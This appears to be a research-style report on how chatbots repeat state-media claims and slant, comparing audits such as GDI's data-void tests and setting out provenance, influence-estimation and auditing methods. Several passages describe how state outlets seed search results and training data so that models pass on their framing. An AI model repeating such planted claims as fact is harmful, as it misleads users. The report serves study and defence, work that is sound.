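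### Why two models repeated claims in 70 percent of answers

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, reports the highest rates. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers looked for stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered, then wrote questions about them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent, with 128 answers from each.

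These rates are for questions that GDI selected because reliable coverage was missing, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would repeat Russian claims when answering typical questions about the war. They also include answers that repeated a claim and then questioned or contradicted it. Claude did this in 60 percent of the answers that repeated a claim, and Mistral in 20 percent.

GDI also reports how often the models presented a repeated claim as true, 28 percent of the time for Claude and 48 percent for Mistral. The share of all answers that did so is therefore:

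Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 = 20 percent

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 = 34 percent

These figures are much closer to the other audits than 70 percent is, even though GDI chose unusually difficult subjects.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that GDI considers false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating as fact that Russia held the village. An audit that uses only one answer per question may therefore give a different result if repeated.

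GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers. With it, they appeared for one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims either way, 10 in one set and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. The result fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that most copies of Chinese state text are on sites with no known link to the government.

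### The same answers can give almost any rate

Alyukov and colleagues published enough detail to show how strongly the choice of questions affects the result. Each question received 32 answers, eight from each chatbot. The rate of links to Pravda sites varies as follows, depending on which answers are included:

| Answers included | Answers with Pravda links | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad questions, all chatbots | 0 of 96 | 0% |
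| All 13 questions, all chatbots | 34 of 416 | 8% |
| Five narrow questions written to match Pravda stories, all chatbots | 20 of 160 | 13% |
| Five questions that produced any links, all chatbots | 34 of 160 | 21% |
| Four questions on which Copilot gave links, Copilot only | 28 of 32 | 88% |

The last two rows contain questions chosen by their results, which no fair audit would do. But an auditor who looks for data voids in advance also skews the sample toward the questions most likely to produce links to state sources. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often users encounter state content, which also depends on how often people ask such questions.

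The audits also measured different things:

| Audit | Questions | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Neutral, leading and malign prompts on 15 false claims | False claims, and links to Pravda | 33.55% repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions | False claims, and links to Pravda | 5% confirmed a claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on the war in Ukraine | Citations | 18% cited a Russian state source |
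| NPR | Neutral and leading questions on 15 false claims | False claims, and citations | About 75% debunked |
| Lin and Blachez | Neutral and leading questions on ten false claims | False claims, and set phrases | 24% repeated a claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| Demos, as described by Nilsson-Julien | Prompts on 50 stories from one outlet | Treatment of false claims and their source | 16.6% served the outlet's interests |
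| GDI | Questions on subjects chosen as data voids | Contested or false claims | 70% and 71% repeated a claim |

Differences in date and in the chatbots tested make the comparison even looser. But the two 2026 audits that used neutral and leading English questions about false claims found fairly similar failure rates, at about a quarter of answers.

### The two nearest measures of slant

Lin and Blachez also counted set phrases from Chinese official language, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China". Among answers to neutral and leading questions, 18 percent of those in Mandarin and 7 percent of those in English contained such phrases. NewsGuard presents this as a measure of bias in answers that may contain no provable falsehood, so it comes closer to measuring slant than the count of false claims.

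The measure is still crude. An answer may quote a phrase to explain Beijing's position, and Lin and Blachez do not say whether they excluded quotations. A fixed Chinese phrase is also easier to find in Chinese than in English, where a chatbot might translate it in several ways. And an answer can favour Beijing by leaving things out, without using any official phrase.

The Estonian government sponsored the other test, a benchmark that the Institute of the Estonian Language released in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models without web search. It tests what the models learned in training, which the audits of searching chatbots can't separate from the effect of search results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the answer repeated Russian talking points.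 Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2, while Mistral's were in the bottom third.

The benchmark covers 14 Russian narratives, on topics such as the status of Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), it aims to measure whether models avoid taking positions that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model could therefore score badly for defending Russia's view without saying anything false, so the benchmark partly measures stance.

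However, the standard comes from one side, because the Institute of the Estonian Language chose the narratives with Propastop, a volunteer group that supports Estonia's defence, and Propastop's experts validated the scoring. Most governments and historians would agree with them that the Soviet annexation was illegal. The line between propaganda and legitimate criticism is less clear on a question such as NATO's history, where a high score could reflect agreement with Estonia as well as accuracy. Claude was the judge and could also have favoured its own company's models. Outsiders can examine this because the institute's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, links to the underlying data.

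All the audits described here tested only claims from Russia, China or Iran, so they do not show whether chatbots are as likely to repeat state outlets from Israel, Qatar or the United States. A chatbot that avoids repeating RT might still repeat a government-funded site that few fact-checkers have examined.

### What the companies replied

Google told NPR that it disagreed with the test's methods. It said that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity has some force, since no audit measured how often real users ask about these claims. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help show how common such questions are.

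Google also said it had already updated some of the answers. The searches that had failed on Bing no longer produced an AI summary after NPR shared them with Microsoft. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but repeating an audit with published questions could therefore exaggerate how much a product has improved.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that Demos had tested its raw model, not its finished assistant. In its reply to Lin and Blachez, Mistral said that the assistant relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones. Their audit, unlike Demos's, tested the finished assistant, which cited Xinhua for the false story about the petition.

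Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when sources conflict or "carry a particular viewpoint". This reply is the most relevant to slant because it concerns a source's perspective as well as its accuracy. NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of reliable coverage may have caused both the failures and the citations.

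### When citing a state outlet passes on its slant

A state outlet is often the best source for what its government says. If a user asks how Beijing justifies its claim to Taiwan, an answer can harmlessly cite Xinhua if it presents the claim as Beijing's. A chatbot can also use a state outlet to show where a false story came from. When the researchers asked about the Taiwanese petition in NPR's test, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. GDI also sees no problem with citing state outlets if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context.

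The risk grows when an answer doesn't identify the original source. In ISD's test, ChatGPT responded to requests for a list of Ukrainian war crimes by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. It listed the article beside verified sources, where a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it came from the Russian government.

Naming the source doesn't always remove its framing. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody else had confirmed it, but kept the ministry's word "liberated". Some of Mistral's answers put the word in quotation marks, which at least shows readers that the word is the ministry's. "Captured" would describe the same event without implying that the village needed to be freed.

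Omission is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot cites Arden's news agency for the 1884 treaty on the invented island of Corrin but leaves out the islanders' vote to stay with Belmar. The answer passes on the agency's slant, but checking for false claims or counting citations would not distinguish it from an answer that cited the agency only for Arden's official position.

Data voids may also last longer for slanted news than for false claims. NPR reports that research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims once the articles enter its training data. Such articles often fill the void when a false story spreads widely, but they rarely follow an accurate but slanted one, so the facts it omits may stay out of a chatbot's search results until an independent reporter covers the same subject.

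## How provenance tracking and auditing could detect the slant

Fact-checking and quality filters miss slanted content because its claims are accurate and its prose is usually well edited.

Some newer retrieval defences could make slant worse. Yang and colleagues discuss TrustRAG, which looks for documents that stand apart from the main groups, and GRADA, which raises the rank of documents that resemble many others. In the invented dispute over Corrin, the hundred similar articles from Arden's news agency would form one large group. The local newspaper's report that the islanders voted to stay with Belmar could look like an outlier, and such a defence might discard the only document that mentions the vote.

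To detect slant, auditors need evidence such as who published a text, where its wording came from, or how a model's answers change when that text is removed.

### Lists of state outlets

The simplest method is to compare web addresses with a list of state outlets. An outsider can apply it to any open web corpus or to the links in a chatbot's answer.

The most detailed list is State Media Monitor, which Li and colleagues used to find state media in web corpora. In 2025 it covered 606 outlets in 170 countries and classed 512 of them as captured or controlled, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025).

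State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out three tests. An outlet is predominantly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. The government controls its governance if it owns most of the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds. The third test, which is the hardest to apply, is whether journalists can make editorial decisions independently. The results place each outlet on one of seven levels:

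| Level | Editorial line | Funding and governance |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Government controls it | State funds and manages the outlet |
| Captured public | Government controls it | Public ownership or state management, but often no proof of majority state funding |
| Captured private | Government controls it | Private ownership with political ties |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Independent | State funds and manages the outlet |
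| Independent, state-funded | Independent | State funds the outlet |
| Independent, state-managed | Independent | State manages the outlet |
| Independent public | Independent | Safeguards limit state influence |

The list's 2024 edition covered almost 7,000 television channels, newspapers and other assets but left out their websites, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024). Li and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest web addresses and checked each one by hand, which produced 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets.

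They looked for current addresses, so their list can miss older articles from an outlet that has moved or closed. For example, six North Korean propaganda sites aimed at South Korea had gone offline by 12 January 2024, according to State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Asia in 2026* (2026). Older crawls may still contain the sites' pages.

Captured private outlets are the hardest to document because the government does not officially own them. State Media Monitor cites reports that the Hungarian government controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation.

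Even a perfect list of outlets would miss most of the copied text, since only 12 percent of the Chinese web documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state wording came from known government or news sites. It would also miss propaganda posted in comment sections, which appears under the address of an unrelated site. Auditors can therefore use a list to measure how much a government publishes under its own name, but not how far the material spreads.

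### Searching for state wording

Text matching can find copies of state text wherever they appear, such as a script posted on a school's website or quoted in a foreign newspaper. The auditor needs a reference collection of state text and access to the corpus, so the method works on open corpora but not on a company's private data. It fails when a writer paraphrases or translates the script, and it can't detect an editor who copies only the agency's choice of facts.

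A memorisation probe tests whether a model can complete a known text, and it works without access to the training data. DFRLab used a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised, though Waight and colleagues got results from commercial models with short phrases. DFRLab's probe also recovered phone numbers and addresses from public relations firms' announcements. A successful probe therefore shows that a text was in the training data, but not that it influenced the views in the model's answers.

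Auditors could improve these tests by adding state phrases first published after the model's training data ends. The model can complete those only by guessing, so its success rate on them would show how much of the main result comes from guessing.

### Matching an answer to its training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that connects answers from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models to training text. The tool compares an answer with the model's full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about 4.5 seconds.

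The search is fast because of how the tool indexes the data. The index records every position in the training text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. All the places where a phrase occurs therefore sit next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and the tool can find them without reading the whole collection. It then works in five steps:

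1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. It scores each passage by multiplying together how common each of its tokens is. It keeps the lowest-scoring passages, which are long or contain unusual words. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 passages for an average answer of 458 tokens.
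3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

The documents it finds are only moderately relevant. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

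The second step suits official slogans. If an OLMo model used the Chinese phrase "whole-process people's democracy", the tool would probably keep it and show where it occurs. It would be less likely to keep a single slanted verb such as "rejoined". The third step is a problem for auditors, because ten random documents are too few to show what share of a phrase's sources belongs to a government. They would need to compare all the matches with a list of outlets.

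Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The tool also needs the complete training data, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model whose developer keeps the data private.

Small changes to a text can defeat exact matching too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a partial-overlap method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Newspapers that reprint a government script often change it slightly, so partial overlap is probably better for state news as well.

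### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence estimation does not need shared wording. It tries to predict how an answer would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Retraining once for every document is impossible, so researchers use an approximation:

influence(z, a) = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document and a is the answer. The calculation has four steps:

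1. Compute g(a), the gradient for the answer. This shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error in predicting that answer.
2. Compute g(z), the same quantity for the training document.
3. Adjust for H, the Hessian, which describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters change.
4. Multiply the results. A high score means that training on the document should have made the answer more likely.

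Calculating H exactly takes too much computation for a large model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations, the simplest of which leaves H out. They trained small models on a full corpus and again without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full corpus learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have taught it, so a good method should rank them highly.

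The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Results varied with the property, model size and method. The researchers also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Another weakness of the method, when applied to state news, is that it estimates the effect of removing a single document. If a developer removed one of Arden's hundred articles, the model would still learn about the treaty from the other 99. Each article could get a low score even though together they determine the answer.

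Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. An influence method called TRAK recovered about 90 percent of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10 percent when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

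Part of the problem is that the evidence sits in a few tokens, while the usual methods average over the whole document. The standard calculation also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently:

standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

In this formula, p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If p is 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the alternative gradient, which is based on the odds of predicting the token correctly. A slogan that appears thousands of times in the training data is likely to have a high p, so standard methods could underestimate the influence of the text that a government repeats most.

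Yu and colleagues raised the share of right documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods by switching to the log-odds gradient and counting only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share rose from 1 to 100 percent. But an ordinary keyword search also did well, and the model only had to give a single correct token. A stance spread across a paragraph would be much harder to trace.

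### Tracing a stance instead of a sentence

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements in several languages. Little of the model's output matched the training data word for word, and the matches were mostly in the reasoning around a judgement rather than the judgement itself. The same may be true of political answers. The tool might find sources for a sentence about Corrin's 1884 treaty but none for the conclusion that Arden has the better claim.

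Influence estimation could come closer with a comparison that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar and facts. They scored each training sentence twice, once for its influence on a correct sentence and once for its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, and subtracted:

difference = influence(z, version 1) − influence(z, version 2)

An auditor could use "Crimea rejoined Russia" as version 1 and "Russia annexed Crimea" as version 2, then add up the score differences across each outlet's articles. The total would depend less on any single document, but repetition could still lower all the scores. No published study seems to have tried this with state news.

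Some recent work goes beyond facts. *f-INE* (2025) applies influence estimation to a model trained on 50 slanted examples about each of several public figures. One example lists two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then adds that critics find them "more about optics than effective change". This example is closer to slanted news than an invented fact is, but it contains an explicit criticism that the model can learn, unlike slant by omission.

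In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained model to make an answer more likely, and separately less likely, then measure which training texts become easier or harder for it to predict. They say the method is suitable for tracing style as well as facts. Style is closer to framing than facts are, but two articles in the same sober style can still favour opposite sides.

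The document that most influences a model's wording may not be the one that most changes its stance. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) trained models on texts about animal welfare and found that moral and evaluative language shifted the models' reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. It also cites a study of how Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates affected a model's predictions, in which concrete text about companies' commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards. The two studies used different texts and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. But an auditor who relied on influence scores alone might pick out the wrong articles.

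Auditors could also measure the stance of the whole corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used software to label the political leaning of documents and their stance on policy issues, after checking the stance labels against a new set of labelled training documents. If auditors combined such labels with a list of state outlets, they could estimate how much of a corpus's slant each government supplied under its own name. They would still have to retrain a model without those documents to show that the documents caused the model's stance.

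### Signed provenance

Publishers can also attach proof of origin to their work. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of a file, and adds a record of who made the file and how they edited it. It then signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails.

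A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key issued the file, but not that its contents are true or complete. Arden's news agency could sign all its articles about Corrin, and every signature would be valid. The signatures would still help a search system, which could use them to name the agency in its answers or limit how many documents it takes from one publisher.

Signatures help much less when a government secretly publishes through someone else. A commercial newspaper that prints a script on the government's orders would sign it as its own article. The C2PA record can list the earlier material that a file is based on, but the newspaper would have to be willing to name the government as the source. The Iraqi newspapers that printed articles written by American troops could have signed those as their own too.

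C2PA was developed mainly for images, audio and video, and people can easily copy text without its record. Extracting text for training data would also discard the record, so a developer would have to check the signature first and store the result with the article. Most of the web is unsigned, so a missing signature would reveal little about a page.

### An outline for auditing answers

Most developers keep their training data private, so outside auditors have to rely on answers. The tests in earlier studies each leave a gap. Comparing languages misses a slant that is equally strong in all of them, a stance score does not show where the slant came from, and removing sources from a search reveals nothing about training. An audit that combined them could work as follows:

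1. Choose 100 contested topics in which a government has a stake and 100 control topics in which it has none. Write five questions on each, and word about half of the questions so that "no" is the answer that favours the government.
2. Have specialists from opposing sides list the facts that a fair answer to each question should mention. Publish the lists before testing.
3. Translate the questions into the government's language, English and a third language, and have people check the translations.
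4. Ask each question without web search, with normal search, with state outlets removed from the results, and with an equal number of other documents removed instead.
5. Ask each version three times, because chatbots can change their answers, as Mistral did in the test by GDI.
6. Translate all the answers into one language to hide the language of the question. Use judges from a different developer than the tested model, and have people label a sample from each language.

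The audit would produce 36,000 answers (1,000 questions × 3 languages × 4 conditions × 3 repeats). That is practical, since Chupilkin collected almost twice as many scores for one study.

The judges would give each answer a stance, and the auditors would average these as Yang and colleagues did. They would also need a measure of omission, which the specialists' lists make possible:

fact balance = share of one side's facts included − share of the other side's facts included

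Suppose an answer about Corrin mentions all three facts that favour Arden but only one of the three that favour Belmar. Its fact balance is 3/3 − 1/3, or +0.67. A judge who looked only for an explicit conclusion might call it neutral.

The results of Yang and colleagues help to set the sample size. They used 42 topics with five questions each, and their comparisons between two conditions had an average standard error of about 0.055. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the change must be about 2.8 times the standard error. To detect a change of 0.10 in the stance score, an auditor would need:

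42 × (2.8 × 0.055 / 0.10)² ≈ 100 topics

This assumes that answers about the new topics vary as much as theirs did. Comparing the contested topics with the control topics combines the uncertainty of both groups, so an auditor with 100 topics in each could detect a difference of about 0.14. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in this comparison would take about 200 topics in each group.

Adding questions on the same topic helps an audit less than adding topics, because answers about one dispute tend to lean the same way. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled whole topics when calculating their margins of error. They also tested whether refusals could change the result by counting every refusal as an answer for, against or neutral in turn, and their defence still appeared to help each time. An auditor who makes many comparisons should also correct for chance findings, as Yang and colleagues did.

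The four search conditions help locate the cause. If the slant falls when the auditors remove state outlets, but not when they remove the same number of other documents, the retrieved state articles are probably responsible. If the slant appears without any search, it comes from training. For an open model, the auditors could repeat the test on the base version to see whether the slant existed before post-training.

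Removing sources requires some control over the search. GDI did this with Claude by blocking a list of sites. If a chatbot doesn't allow blocking, auditors could save the search results and give them to the model directly, but that would test the model and not the product people use.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, a developer that scrapes the web must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used.

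The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

An outsider can compare these domains with a list of state outlets to see whether a developer scraped RT or Xinhua on a large scale. If the developer names an open corpus such as FineWeb, the outsider can search it and learn much more. No published study seems to have done either for the summaries released so far.

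The template's list of domains does not have to show how many pages came from each site or how many survived filtering. The ranking also covers all languages together, so an outlet that supplies much of the text in a small language such as Uyghur may rank too low to appear. A list of domains also would not identify state scripts on other people's websites. Developers could fix much of this by publishing page counts by outlet and language after filtering.

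### Disputes over labels

An audit based on a list of outlets depends on someone's judgement about who controls each newsroom. The US Agency for Global Media is the clearest example. Under the labels for 2024 and earlier, all 15.7 million English pages from American state media in Li and colleagues' dataset would count as independent. Under the 2025 labels, 58.3 percent of the same pages count as controlled.

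The evidence for the new label is about recent events, so it doesn't show who controlled an article from 2015. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), a profile it has since updated, cites reported interference in editorial decisions at Voice of America. In January 2026, NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. Four journalists allege in a lawsuit that managers made Voice of America publish White House talking points nearly word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

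The agency's label also applies only to its federal broadcasters. State Media Monitor recommends separate assessments for the organisations that the agency funds, such as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Li and colleagues gave these organisations the agency's label too, so their count of controlled American pages may be too high.

An outlet's label can change without any change in its newsroom. The number of outlets in Asia that State Media Monitor lists as state-controlled fell from 86 in 2025 to 64 in 2026, mostly because better financial records moved outlets into the captured public category. State Media Monitor warns against reading the drop as liberalisation. Combining the three controlled levels, as Li and colleagues did, avoids that mistake. But it doesn't help when control really changes, as in Indonesia, where two national broadcasters went from independent to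 state-controlled in a year.

The controlled group is also very mixed, and includes Qatar's Al Jazeera, which many readers would not group with RT. Qatar, Singapore and South Africa together supply 11.9 million controlled pages in English, more than the 10.6 million from Russia and China. Auditors could reduce disputes over the labels by using the label each outlet had in the year a page was published, reporting results for each of the seven levels, and repeating the analysis without the most disputed outlets.

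### What filtering would remove

Developers could use the same lists to exclude state outlets from training data. In English this would remove less than 0.2 percent of recent pages, but the loss would be much larger in some other languages:

| Language | Share of all pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 5.8% |
| Turkmen | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 4.7% |

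These figures are state media's share of each language multiplied by the controlled outlets' share of those pages. As a share of news, the loss would be even greater. Li and colleagues note that web text in small languages is often scarce and of poor quality, so a developer could lose some of the best-edited writing available. The model's answers about the country might then be less informative without being more balanced. Limiting how often the same article appears would be a milder remedy.

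A selective filter can also create its own slant. Russia's RT and Ukraine's Ukrinform both count as state-controlled. A developer that excluded one and kept the other would be taking a side in the two countries' disputes, perhaps for good reasons, and should disclose the choice.

Exclusion works best for retrieval, because an operator can update the list at any time. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that a model with NewsGuard's filters repeated none of a set of false claims, while leading chatbots repeated them 20 percent of the time. But NewsGuard designed the test and sells the filters. In GDI's test, blocking sites made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with false claims. Neither test covered accurate but slanted content.

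Lists also lag behind new sites. A government contractor can register a domain within minutes, while State Media Monitor revises its labels once a year and covers established outlets. GDI recommends updating lists continuously as researchers identify new sites. Fact-checkers can flag a site that publishes falsehoods, but they have nothing to flag on a new site that publishes only accurate articles. Researchers would have to find out who runs that site or notice that its wording matches a known state source.
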